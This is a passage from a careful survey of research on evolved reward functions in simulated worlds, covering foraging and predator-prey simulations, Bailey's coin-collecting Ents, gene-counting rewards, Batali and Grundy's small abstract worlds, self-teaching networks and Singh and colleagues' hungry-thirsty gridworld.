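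A food item gives an agent 1 unit of energy. The agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and more to move, for a total of 0.002 to 0.003, so one item lasts between 333 and 500 steps. The risk of death rises with age and as energy runs low, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. A parent gives 40 per cent of its energy to its child, which appears nearby. The reward has no direct effect on births or deaths.

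The simulation started with 50 agents and ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Kanagawa and Doya repeated it five times with different random seeds. Among the last 5,000 agents in each run, nearly all food weights were positive and most were above 4. If selection had no effect on the weight's sign, all five runs would agree about one time in 16. The 5,000 agents in each run add little further evidence because they share recent ancestors. The size of the weights isn't strong evidence either, since mutation alone can also produce large values. Kanagawa and Doya provide a better comparison by simulating mutation without selection, which spread the weights over all combinations of signs instead of favouring positive food weights.

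The sign of the reward for movement varied between runs. It was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if fatigue discourages agents from wasting energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, so agents were rewarded for spending energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this helps newborns learn by getting them moving before they have found any food, but they think it could disrupt adults that already know how to forage. They suggest testing this explanation by letting the weight change with age, but they don't run that experiment.

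The reward evolved little when food was easy to get, because agents with a poor reward still found enough to reproduce. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step as in the standard one. Their food weights were only slightly positive, and their movement weights showed no clear direction. When food always appeared around the centre, the reward hardly evolved at all. The researchers suspect that being born in the right place then mattered more than learning the right behaviour.

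Kanagawa and Doya also added other kinds of food, each with its own evolving weight. One kind gave only 0.2 units of energy, and its weight ranged from negative to positive. They suggest that disliking poor food may help agents concentrate on better food. But the weight for poisonous food, which reduced the agent's energy, also varied. In most runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for eating poison, although the reward for normal food was larger.

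The taste for poison may simply reflect weak selection on this weight rather than a hidden benefit. An agent that learns to go for normal food may rarely lose enough energy to poison to affect how many children it has, so random mutations can push the weight either way. An evolved reward therefore only partly reflects what was good for the agents' ancestors. Kanagawa and Doya lean towards a similar view, concluding that the reward for the main food stays stable while less important rewards can vary widely, much as preferences do.

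### Fear of predators

An animal that gets eaten can't learn from it, so a useful fear of predators must work before the first attack succeeds. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested whether such a fear would evolve in a world shared by two species. Prey eat food that appears at random places, and predators eat prey. A predator catches prey by touching it with its mouth, a section at the front of its body, and gains 60 per cent of the prey's energy.

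Both species inherit a reward function with four weights:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,\frac{|f|}{F} + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

As before, $n$ counts what the agent has just eaten. The ratio $|f|/F$ is its motor force as a share of the maximum. The sensor reading $s_{\text{pred}}$ is 0 if the agent sees no predator and rises to 1 when the nearest one touches it, and $s_{\text{prey}}$ works the same way for prey. In prey, a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ acts like fear and a positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ acts like a liking for company. With $w_{\text{pred}}=-20$, a touching predator reduces the prey's reward by 2 units per step.

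Each run started with 150 prey and 10 predators and lasted about ten million steps. Under the standard conditions, the prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through only 47 to 59. Predators breed slowly because they need about 240 units of energy to reproduce and gain only 6 to 10 from each catch, so they must make at least 24 catches. In every run, food weights became positive in both species and movement weights became positive in prey. Most prey evolved fear in three of the five runs and a positive reward for seeing predators in the other two.

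Kanagawa and Doya attribute the exceptions to sociality. In both runs, the prey had also evolved a strong liking for other prey, which may have made it unnecessary for individuals to avoid predators. The predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero in those runs, perhaps because they don't need to chase prey that approach them.

The researchers examined one run in which both strategies occurred. At about 5 million steps, the prey split into two lines of descent. One had mostly positive rewards for predators and lived in larger groups. The other had fear, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The two lines coexisted for millions of steps, and the fearful line became the majority between 8 and 9 million steps. The other four runs also contained both kinds of prey. One run can therefore seem to have evolved fear and another the opposite, depending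 on which strategy is in the majority when the researchers count.

These measurements confirm that the two reward functions produce different behaviour, but group size and turning don't show whether prey in groups are eaten less often. An attraction to predators might survive because grouping protects the prey from its effects, which would be a case of shielding. The attraction might also be beneficial in itself, for example if more food is left where predators have reduced the number of prey. Kanagawa and Doya do not test either possibility directly.

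They then varied the predators' mouth size, the food supply and the type of danger. The table shows how many of the runs they started were completed and used, and what the prey evolved.

| World | Runs used | Prey's evolved reward for seeing the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5 | Mostly negative in 3 runs, mostly positive in 2 |
| Predators with larger mouths | 5 of 6 | More negative than in the standard world |
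| 20% less food | 5 of 6 | Similar to the standard world |
| 20% more food | 5 of 13 | Positive in the majority of prey |
| Fixed pitfalls, no predators | 5 of 7 | Positive in all 5 runs |

When predators were better equipped, prey evolved both more fear and a stronger liking for other prey, so grouping did not simply replace fear. With less food, more prey evolved an aversion to each other, perhaps because competition for food mattered more than safety in a group. With extra food, the average number of predators rose from 23 to 25, while the number of prey fell from 349 to 342.

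Predators with large mouths evolved, on average, a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from eating too many prey and then starving. In the run they excluded, the predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey shortly before they died out. This is evidence that greed is bad for the whole predator population, but it doesn't explain how restraint spreads within one, since a predator that eats more than its neighbours can have more offspring while the resulting shortage of prey harms them all. Another explanation is that predators with large mouths catch enough prey by bumping into them, so selection for a positive eating reward is weak. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how many offspring greedy and restrained predators have in the same population.

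The pitfalls were meant to test whether any source of harm would produce fear. An agent that hit one lost 10 units of energy. This loss was severe but often not fatal, and some agents survived three or four hits. The agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls instead of fear. Kanagawa and Doya think this happened because food accumulated around the pitfalls, so seeing one was a sign of food nearby. Many agents died there, but approaching may still have brought them enough energy to reproduce. A designer writing a reward function for this world would probably have punished agents for approaching pitfalls, which might have left them short of food.

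### Rewards that parents change through experience

In the simulations described so far, mutation changed the rewards at random and selection determined which ones persisted. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) instead uses the parent's own life to determine the direction of the change. Its simulated animals, called Ents, eat plants, mate by touching and live for up to about 200 seconds of simulated time, or 10,000 steps. Their reward has seven parts, including food, offspring, pain and the collection of coins. Bailey chose the starting coefficients by hand and fixed the one for pain, while the other six could change.

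An Ent inherits two things from its mother for each part of the reward. One is the coefficient $\theta_i$, which says how much that part pays. The other is an expectation $E_i(\tau)$ of how much reward an Ent should have accumulated from it by age $\tau$. When a mother has a child, the algorithm compares this expectation with $A_i$, the reward she has actually accumulated, and passes on

$$\theta_i^{\text{child}} = \theta_i + \beta_i\,\mathrm{sign}\,(A_i - E_i(\tau))$$

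where $\beta_i$ is a fixed step. If by the age of 100 seconds she has earned more from coins than expected, her child's coin coefficient goes up by one step. If she has earned less, it goes down by one step. The expectation moves in the same direction.

This is partly Lamarckian, because a mother's experience changes the reward function her children inherit. However, her experience determines only the direction of a small step, regardless of whether the activity was useful. A mother that spends her life collecting useless coins passes on a larger reward for collecting them. Ordinary selection removes the habit, because such mothers have fewer children than mothers that collect fewer coins and eat more. Learned behaviour also passes between generations, because all Ents train and use one shared policy network, so a newborn can immediately use what the population has already learned.

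Bailey tested the method by adding coins to the world, which are worthless but initially carry a substantial reward. Populations survived at a constant supply of 30 or fewer coins per ten seconds but always collapsed at 50 or more, because the Ents spent their time collecting coins instead of eating and mating. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. The table shows how many populations survived to the end of the experiment.

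| What could change | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned policy, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with a fixed reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In the surviving populations where only the policy and the rewards could change, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04, while the rewards for food and offspring barely changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them. This is good evidence that a population can greatly reduce a harmful reward while that reward is still harming it.

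The comparison doesn't show that the Lamarckian step is necessary, because none of the conditions let the coefficients mutate at random, as Kanagawa and Doya's do. Random mutation might also have saved the populations, only more slowly, or it might have been too slow to save them. The comparison also doesn't test rewards that change while the policy stays fixed, but such a test would have little point because rewards affect behaviour only through learning.

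In another experiment, Bailey made the coins useful or harmful. When each coin added energy and raised the chance of reproduction, its reward climbed to the maximum of 1 in all 12 runs and the reward for eating fell sharply. Ents also learned to collect these "vitamins" when the coins were new to them and carried a reward close to zero at the start. Ordinary coins introduced in the same way remained unrewarded. When a weak poison slowly became common, it lost nearly all its reward, and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison that became common faster killed all 12. The method therefore works only if rewards can change before the old ones do too much damage.

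When body genes could change as well, the populations facing the slower increase adapted differently. The Ents became smaller, and their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds. They also became very numerous and, by the end, collected coins almost as fast as new ones appeared, even though the reward for each coin was only about 0.03. The faster increase wiped out every such population, possibly because most random changes to the body were harmful and the coins left no time to recover. Bailey points out that one can't infer from an evolved reward's coefficients what goal it serves. A high reward for eating might persist because it helps against starvation, or because eating plants leaves less space for a competing species.

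### Why not reward agents for fitness directly?

If the simulator already knows which agents survive and reproduce, it could simply make that the reward. The fixed reward with which Abrantes and colleagues replace the outer loop does this by counting copies of the agent's genes. At each step, agent $i$ receives

$$r_t^i = \sum_j k(g^i,g^j)$$

where the sum covers all living agents, including $i$ itself, and $k$ is the share of genes that $i$ and $j$ have in common. An agent with 32 genes that has two living children, each sharing half of its genes, receives $1+0.5+0.5=2$ per step from its family. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the expected future copies of its genes, with later copies counting for less. It therefore benefits from leaving its family in a good position.

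The reward requires information that animals don't have. The simulator must compare the genes of every pair of agents and either look beyond an agent's death or estimate what happens afterwards. Abrantes and colleagues use the value estimates of surviving relatives instead of simulating that future. They also tell each agent directly how closely related it is to nearby agents and how large its family is. They say that such a reward comes from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation.

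In a grid world where agents could eat, attack and reproduce, this produced behaviour that looks like the result of natural selection. Agents at first attacked everyone, then learned to spare their relatives. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger family members kill them and take their food. The method also produced larger populations than CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, and its families drove those trained with CMA-ES to extinction when the two met.

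These results support the claim that the reward works, but they don't show that it beats an evolved one, because CMA-ES searched directly for policies and didn't evolve reward functions. Abrantes and colleagues also used a denser version of their reward, which gives more frequent feedback, in several experiments, including those where agents learned to spare relatives and sacrifice themselves. In the experiments with sexual reproduction, they used it to speed up training. Their reward agrees with fitness but can still be hard to learn from, and making a reward easier to learn from is one of the main reasons to have an outer loop.

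The proposal is therefore a reasonable substitute for someone who wants capable agents in a simulated world and has access to all their genes. But its reward already contains fitness, so it can't answer Kanagawa and Doya's question of whether pleasure in food or fear of predators would arise if nobody wrote a reward for survival.

### Identifying the cause

Even without a fitness formula, the designer of a simulated world makes many choices that can determine whether populations survive. Kanagawa and Doya ran ten simulations of about a million steps at each of several energy settings in their first world. At the setting they finally chose, no population died out. When movement used 50% more energy, five of the ten died out, and when it used twice as much, all ten did. Doubling the energy agents used just to stay alive led nine to die out. Evolution could produce a positive food reward only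 because the researchers had first found a world mild enough for agents with nearly random rewards to survive.

Extinction also affects which results can be studied. In the world with extra food, Kanagawa and Doya used only five of the 13 runs because extinctions were frequent. In those five surviving runs, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding. Extra food may make fear less useful, but fearful prey might also have been more common in the runs that died out. Comparing the rewards in all 13 runs shortly before the first extinction would help separate these explanations.

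Pitfalls differ from predators in several ways. They don't move, seldom kill in one hit and don't multiply when they do harm, and food collects around them. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that hunting, lethality and changing numbers matter for the evolution of fear, but any one of these differences alone might explain the result. A stronger test would change one at a time, for example by using pitfalls that always kill or harmless objects that chase the agents.

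The experiment in which food moved from corner to corner comes closer to isolating one cause. Its agents ate about as much per step as those in the standard world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, compared with three of five in the standard world. Kanagawa and Doya take this as support for the idea that moving food makes learning more important and favours rewards that save energy. They may be right, but five runs per world are too few to be sure. If moving the food had no effect and two of the ten runs ended up positive by chance, there would be a 2 in 9 chance that both were in the standard world.

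More runs would help show which results are due to chance, but they wouldn't help interpret the rewards. Nobody has calculated how many descendants an agent in these worlds can expect after it approaches a predator or eats poison, because the answer depends on what every other agent is doing. Without that number, one can't tell whether an unexpected reward helps agents reproduce, makes no difference, or harms them but hasn't yet been removed by selection. Batali and Grundy avoided the problem by using abstract worlds small enough for them to calculate the true fitness of every state.

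## Small abstract worlds where the true fitness of every state is known

Each world in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) is a table of 16 numbered states and four actions, with no food, predators or physical space. The table lists the state that each action leads to and the fitness of every state, which is +1, 0 or −1. An agent's fitness is the average value of the states its actions lead to, so a reader can check, state by state, whether an evolved reward agrees with fitness.

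Batali and Grundy's agents receive much less information about their fitness than Ackley and Littman's did. The inputs to Ackley and Littman's evaluation network included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents reproduced and which died. Batali and Grundy's agents receive only the number of the current state, written as four binary digits, such as 1100 for state 12, and nothing in this input indicates which digits matter for fitness.

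### Three worlds and their difficulty

In the world called count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s are good, states with three or four are bad, and the rest are neutral. An agent does well if it adds a 1 when there are few and removes a 1 when there are many.

In mod-inc, actions are numbered 0 to 3, and each moves the agent ahead by that many states. Fitness cycles through −1, 0 and +1 as the state number rises. In small-world, fitness repeats every four states: 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, 1, 5, 9 and 13 are bad, and the others are neutral. Each action moves the agent one, two or three states ahead, but how far a given action goes depends on the state, in a pattern that repeats every three states and so does not line up with the fitness pattern.

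Batali and Grundy measure difficulty in three ways. Fitness difficulty is high if states with similar binary numbers differ a lot in fitness, because experience of one state is a poor guide to similar ones. Physics difficulty is high if the four actions available in a state lead to states with very different numbers. Action difficulty is high if those four states differ a lot in fitness, so the agent's choice of action matters.

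| Measure | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness difficulty | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Physics difficulty | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Action difficulty | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

### How the agents learn and reproduce

The simplest agents have one feed-forward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. Its inputs are the four digits of the state, and its two outputs give the number of an action in binary. Without learning, the inherited weights stay fixed for life.

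The learning version adds an inherited evaluation network, which Batali and Grundy call a reinforcement network. After each action, this network takes in the new state and produces a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, learning makes the agent more likely to repeat that action in the same state. Otherwise, learning pushes the action network towards the opposite digits, at a tenth of the speed. As with Ackley and Littman's agents, only selection can improve the evaluation network, because it never receives any information about fitness.

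A learning agent also needs to try things out, so it treats its outputs as probabilities. If an output unit has the value $o$, the corresponding digit of the action is 1 with probability

$$p = \frac{o^5}{o^5+(1-o)^5}$$

An output of 0.5 is equally likely to give a 0 or a 1, while an output of 0.6 gives a 1 with probability 0.88. Behaviour therefore quickly becomes regular as learning moves the outputs away from 0.5.

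One epoch takes the agent through all 16 states once. Learning agents live for 100 or 500 epochs (1,600 or 8,000 actions). Fitness counts from the first action, so mistakes made while learning lower an agent's score even if it ends up behaving perfectly.

Each population has 60 agents, which start with random weights. Fitter agents are more likely to become parents, and most children receive a parent's starting weights with random noise added. In a quarter of these cases, the two networks come from different parents. To preserve variety, a quarter of each new generation consists of exact copies of randomly chosen agents. Inheritance is Darwinian, so agents do not pass on what they learn during their lifetimes. Batali and Grundy ran every combination of world, design and lifetime ten times.

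### When learning pays

The table gives the average fitness of the feed-forward agents at generation 200.

| World | No learning | 100 epochs of learning | 500 epochs of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In count-flip, 100 epochs of learning lowered fitness slightly, and the other differences in count-flip and mod-inc could be due to chance.

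These scores can be compared within a world but not between worlds. Batali and Grundy describe each score as a plain average, but in count-flip even perfect behaviour would average only 0.44. The best action leads to a good state from eight of the 16 states, to a neutral state from seven, and to a bad state from state 15, which gives $(8-1)/16$. The printed 0.685 must therefore be on a different scale, so it doesn't show that the agents mastered count-flip better than small-world.

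Batali and Grundy attribute the benefit of learning to a division of labour in which evolution identifies which states are good and learning identifies which actions lead to them. This division helps if judging states and predicting the effects of actions are each easier than directly finding the right action for every state. Both tasks are easy in small-world, and neither is easy in mod-inc. In count-flip, finding the right action directly is already easy, so learners gain little and are still hurt by their early mistakes.

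The difficulty values support this explanation only loosely. The ratio of fitness difficulty to action difficulty is 0.58 in small-world and 0.65 in mod-inc, and the ratio of physics difficulty to action difficulty is 1.04 and 1.07. The two worlds are much alike by these measures, yet learning helped only in small-world. Small-world differs in that its fitness and physics are both easier in absolute terms than in either of the other worlds. The explanation is sensible, but with only three worlds and one clear success, other explanations would fit too.

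The benefit of learning also depends on how agents choose their actions. In a second design, a network takes a state and a possible action and outputs a number, and the agent favours the action with the highest number. Without learning, these agents reached 0.771 in count-flip and 0.594 in mod-inc, the best results in those worlds of any design, including those that learned. With 500 epochs of learning, in which the network learned to predict the evaluation network's output, they reached only 0.616 and 0.430. In small-world, learning made no clear difference.

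### An evolved reward that overrates three states

In small-world, the correlation between the feed-forward agents' evolved reward and true fitness rose to just over 0.7 by generation 200. Batali and Grundy print the networks of one agent from that generation. Its evaluation network gives nearly 1 to all four good states and low values to all four bad ones, but it departs from true fitness by also giving high values to three neutral states (0.992 to state 2, 1.000 to state 10 and 0.745 to state 14).

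Batali and Grundy use state 12 to show how this error can help. None of the four actions there leads to a good state, and two lead to a bad one.

| Action in state 12 | Next state | True fitness | Output of the evaluation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |

At birth, this agent's most likely choice in state 12 is action 0, which leads to the bad state 13. Because of the high value for state 14, learning strengthens only action 1, and by the end of training the agent almost always chooses it.

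If the evaluation network gave high values only to the four good states, learning would treat every action in state 12 as wrong. After action 0 (binary 00), it would push the agent towards action 3 (binary 11), which leads to the same bad state. Overrating state 14 gives the agent somewhere to settle. The high values for states 2 and 10 do the same for an agent in state 0 or state 8, from which it also can't reach a good state.

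Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted reward has advantages over an accurate one, but their table also shows a disadvantage. In one pass through all 16 states, the agent's preferred actions earn 1 point at birth and 10 after learning, while perfect behaviour would earn 12. The agent misses the last two points because of overrated neutral states. From state 7, it could reach the good state 8, but it learns to go to state 10, which is neutral and has an equally high value. From state 11, it could reach the good state 12 but goes to state 14.

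A rough calculation casts further doubt on the claimed advantage. It assumes that an agent picks at random among the actions that lead to a state with a value above 0.5, or among all four actions if there are none. Such an agent would earn an average of 8.6 points per pass with the evolved reward, and 10.5 with a reward that gives high values only to the four good states. The calculation ignores an effect that could favour the evolved reward. Because a single network controls behaviour in all 16 states, constant correction in state 12 might disturb what the agent has learned elsewhere. Batali and Grundy didn't test agents that received the true fitness as their reward, which would have settled the matter.

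The distortion may be the easiest approximation to find. Apart from state 6, the evolved reward follows the rule that even-numbered states are good, which depends on a single binary digit. That rule separates all the good states from all the bad ones, and its correlation with true fitness is 0.71, almost exactly the level the populations reached. An agent of the second design evolved nearly the same values, including the low one for state 6. Its learning rule could have used an intermediate value for neutral states, so the yes-or-no signal in the first design can't be the whole reason for the error.

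Batali and Grundy suggest that overrated states also help by keeping the agent in a small part of the world, which it then learns better. This is hard to reconcile with their procedure, in which every epoch takes the agent through all 16 states whatever it does.

The third design has a clearer case of a harmless distortion. One network learns to predict the next state, and the inherited evaluation network rates the prediction. In the agent that Batali and Grundy examined, the predicting network almost always gave 1 as the first digit, even after training on the true results. This merges states 0 and 8, 1 and 9, and so on. The two states in each pair have the same fitness in small-world, so merging them loses no information about fitness, and the evaluation network only has to rate eight states correctly.

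Over the generations, this design's predictions became less accurate while its fitness rose. Batali and Grundy trace this to the start of the evolution, when the evaluation networks were nearly random. Accurate predictions had no advantage then, so selection favoured pairs of networks whose errors happened to produce good actions. Later evaluation networks had to work with the distorted predictions. On this account, the distortions persist partly because of the order in which things evolved, and they are not necessarily better than accurate predictions would be.

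### How learned behaviour became inborn

To separate learning from inborn behaviour, Batali and Grundy ran a control in which agents inherited their evaluation network but started life with random action weights. All good behaviour then had to be learned within 100 epochs.

The feed-forward agents, which had no inborn behaviour to build on, evolved rewards about as accurate as before, but their fitness was significantly lower in all three worlds. The printed agent shows one way inborn behaviour can help. In state 9, its reward doesn't distinguish between the neutral state 10 and the good state 12, but the agent is born preferring the action that leads to 12.

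Agents of the second design lost even more fitness in this control, yet their rewards became more accurate than when they could inherit action weights. One would expect this from shielding, because agents in the control have no inborn behaviour to make up for a poor evaluation network. Ackley and Littman inferred shielding from rates of genetic change in one population, while this control compares populations that differ only in what they inherit.

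Batali and Grundy also measured how agents' fitness rose within a lifetime in small-world, at different points in evolution. Agents of the first generation didn't improve, because their evaluation networks were random. By generation 20, agents improved as they learned. In later generations they improved further, but they also did better at birth. In one run of the second design, newborns at generation 400 did better than generation 20 agents that had learned for 100 epochs.

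This is an example of Baldwin's second claim, but here a reward that makes learning useful has to evolve first, a step that Hinton and Nowlan left out. The set-up meets two of Downing's conditions, since the world never changes and learning has a disadvantage. The curves alone don't show that learning was necessary, since agents without learning also evolved good inborn behaviour, and in the second design they did about as well as the learning agents in small-world.

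### Two other designs for an inherited learning signal

Todd and Miller (1991) simulated agents that live in one of two underwater feeding patches and have to decide whether to eat what floats past. Some of it is food and some is poison, and an agent gets no feedback on which it has eaten. It can only learn to associate a colour, red or green, with food or poison. The agents' networks have three nodes and use Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between nodes that are active together. Evolution combined with Hebbian learning did better than either alone.

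The learning signal here is an inborn response to a feature of the environment that correlates with fitness. Batali and Grundy report that the agents' use of this signal had a U-shaped relationship with its accuracy. They also caution that Todd and Miller fitted the task closely to the network, which may be why such tiny networks could both learn and evolve.

Nolfi and Parisi (1993) had agents inherit a signal that specifies an action instead of rating a result. The agents looked for food on a grid, and their networks had two sets of outputs. One set moved the agent. The other, the teaching outputs, had fixed inherited weights and supplied targets for the first set. After every step, learning moved the first set closer to these targets. As in Batali and Grundy's work, learned behaviour gradually became inborn. The evolved teaching signals were useful but unpredictable.

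*Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes a later experiment by Nolfi and Parisi that tested whether learning helps an agent whose teaching outputs specify what to do, since such an agent could do it directly. A small wheeled robot had to find an invisible target in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. The walls were either dark, which its sensors detected only from about 1 centimetre away, or bright, which they detected from 6 centimetres. Robots that learned could adapt to the walls they met, and they outperformed robots with fixed weights.

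When the researchers let the teaching outputs drive the wheels, performance dropped significantly. It also stayed low when the robots kept their teaching weights but began with random action weights. When the researchers randomized the teaching weights instead, learning destroyed the ability the robots had at birth. The teaching signal therefore produced good behaviour only by changing the particular action weights that had evolved with it, and was not itself a description of good behaviour. By changing how the robot moved, it also changed the sensor readings the robot learned from next.

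It is less certain whether self-teaching improves on fixed behaviour. Williams and Bounds (1993) studied a task similar to the first foraging task and found that simple networks did better without self-teaching. Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, looked for the conditions under which self-teaching helps. Their agents had to bury food in summer to survive the winter, when there was none. When the agents had inputs for the season and their own energy, self-teaching did not help, because fixed weights were enough for them to choose when to bury food and when to eat.

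Without those two inputs, an agent with fixed weights has to treat every food item it stands on the same way. These agents evolved to eat every item and lived for about 410 days. Self-teaching agents were born burying food, later switched to eating it, and lived for about 450 days. When each weight could also evolve its own learning rate, agents switched back and forth between the two and regularly reached the limit of 5,000 days.

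The agents' changing weights served as a clock, which the network otherwise lacked. The agents didn't learn anything about their world that their ancestors hadn't been selected for. Robinson and Bullinaria think a network with a built-in timer could quite likely have done as well with fixed weights. So outperforming agents that don't learn isn't enough to show that an evolved signal has taught an agent something about its surroundings.

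### From 16 states to larger worlds

Batali and Grundy call any generalization from their three worlds provisional. The most important simplification is that fitness depends only on the next state. An agent never has to accept a poor state now to reach a better one later, so rewarding an intermediate step, like the click in the dial example, would serve no purpose. The worlds are also deterministic, and the agent can observe the full state. The results can show that a reward without access to fitness may evolve well enough to guide learning, but not how well evolution handles delayed consequences, which are a main reason for rewarding anything other than the task itself.

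The agents also never meet a new situation. Every state occurs 100 or 500 times in each life, and its fitness and the results of each action stay the same for all generations, so selection has tested the reward on exactly the states where the agents use it. In a larger world, most states an agent meets may be new to both it and its ancestors. A rule like "even-numbered states are good" does little harm in small-world because no bad state has an even number, but in another world it could lead agents to harmful states.

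A longer life can disrupt an evolved learning signal even when the agent meets no new states. *Robustness in the long run*, by Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes self-teaching robots whose behaviour became unpredictable when they ran for longer than the lifetime used during evolution.

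## Reward searches in gridworlds and foraging tasks

In Batali and Grundy's worlds, every action affects fitness immediately. In a gridworld, where an agent moves between the squares of a grid, a choice can lead to a meal a dozen actions later. In 2009, Singh and colleagues used gridworlds to find which reward functions bring a learner the most fitness in one lifetime.

Singh and colleagues listed thousands of reward functions, ran learners with each one and looked for the highest average fitness. The search was evolutionary only in its framing, since it had no generations, parents or mutations. They stress that their formula for the best reward does not depend on any particular evolutionary process. The results can therefore show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether an evolving population would find them.

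### Hunger and thirst

The hungry-thirsty world is a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide it into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. Food and water can be arranged in 12 ways, and each agent keeps the same arrangement for life. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink, and its moves sometimes fail.

Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, so it is effectively the number of meals eaten. Drinking doesn't increase fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

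The learner uses Q-learning and usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes acts at random. It observes its position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty, which gives 36 × 4 = 144 situations. With six actions in each, it has 864 values to learn in a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

Each candidate reward function gives one number between −1 and 1 for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The list had 3,240 candidates, which works out at seven or eight possible values per combination. The researchers ran each candidate with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and counted its best result. The winner was this one:

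| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Thirst doesn't count toward fitness, but every reward function that beat the best task reward included a penalty for it. In the reward function that gave the highest fitness, a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

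A thirsty agent can't eat, so an agent is thirsty just after a meal only if thirst returns on that same step. This happens after one meal in ten, and the agent can't influence it. Given the two large numbers in the table, a meal is therefore worth 0.55 on average, and a reward of 0.55 in both rows would probably work about as well. The difference between the two numbers isn't evidence of a preference for being thirsty after eating.

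Singh and colleagues compared the winner with two kinds of task reward. The simple kind, which is positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The other kind can also give a small negative reward on every step without a meal, which makes the agent explore. The agent's value estimates start close to zero. If each step without a meal gives a reward of $-0.01$ and the discount factor is 0.99, never eating has a value of $-0.01/(1-0.99)=-1$, so the starting values are much too high. The value of an action falls when the agent tries it, and the agent then turns to actions it has tried less. Much of the winner's advantage over the simple task reward may come from this effect, which has nothing to do with water. The support for rewarding the agent for avoiding thirst therefore comes from the comparison with the better task reward.

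The highest of 3,240 averages is also partly due to luck, and the best task reward was chosen from a much shorter list. The researchers report that the difference is significant at the $10^{-5}$ level, but an ordinary significance test doesn't account for choosing the winner from thousands of candidates. The pattern across candidates is stronger evidence. None of the rewards that beat the task reward favoured thirst, whereas some would have if the difference were due to luck.

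### Why a reward for drinking helps a slow learner

In this example, a thirsty agent is standing at the food, five squares from water. To eat again, it has to move five squares to the water, drink, move five squares back and eat, which takes 12 actions. The following calculation is a constructed illustration that uses a learning rate of 0.1 and rewards only meals, at 1 each.

1. The agent completes the trip once by chance. Only the last action, eating, gains value, and its estimate rises from 0 to 0.1.
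2. On the second trip, the move just before eating gains value because it leads to a situation where eating already has some. Its estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099.
3. On the third trip, the move before that one rises to 0.00098. This is no larger than the random starting values, which Singh and colleagues drew from the range −0.001 to 0.001.
4. The first move towards the water gains nothing until the twelfth trip, and its first gain is far too small to outweigh the random starting values.

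Until these estimates have grown, the agent has little to guide it when it is thirsty. Even after a drink, its chance of making five moves without becoming thirsty again is only $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, so on about two trips in five it reaches the food but can't eat.

With the thirst penalty, drinking immediately raises the agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step. The first drink therefore raises the agent's estimate for drinking, and this value only has to spread back over the five moves that lead to the water. A wandering agent also reaches the water much more often than it completes the whole trip. It soon learns to drink when thirsty, so it spends more of its time able to eat, and it learns the rest of the trip from its meals.

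The reward thus splits one long learning problem into two shorter ones, which matters mainly while the agent is still learning. Singh and colleagues point out that the simple task reward would also lead to the behaviour with the highest fitness if the agent had enough time, an unchanging world and a learning algorithm that reaches the best policy.

The penalty for thirst has to be small for the same reason as the reward for a click in the dial example. An agent that gains too much from avoiding thirst will settle for drinking.

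### Boxes that hold food

Psychologists have long debated why animals and people take an interest in things other than food and drink. In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Under Clark Hull's drive theory, such an activity could become rewarding only if the animal had learned to associate it with meeting a bodily need. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that association. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the enjoyment of exploring and handling things as an inborn reward, and designed the boxes world to show how selection could produce it.

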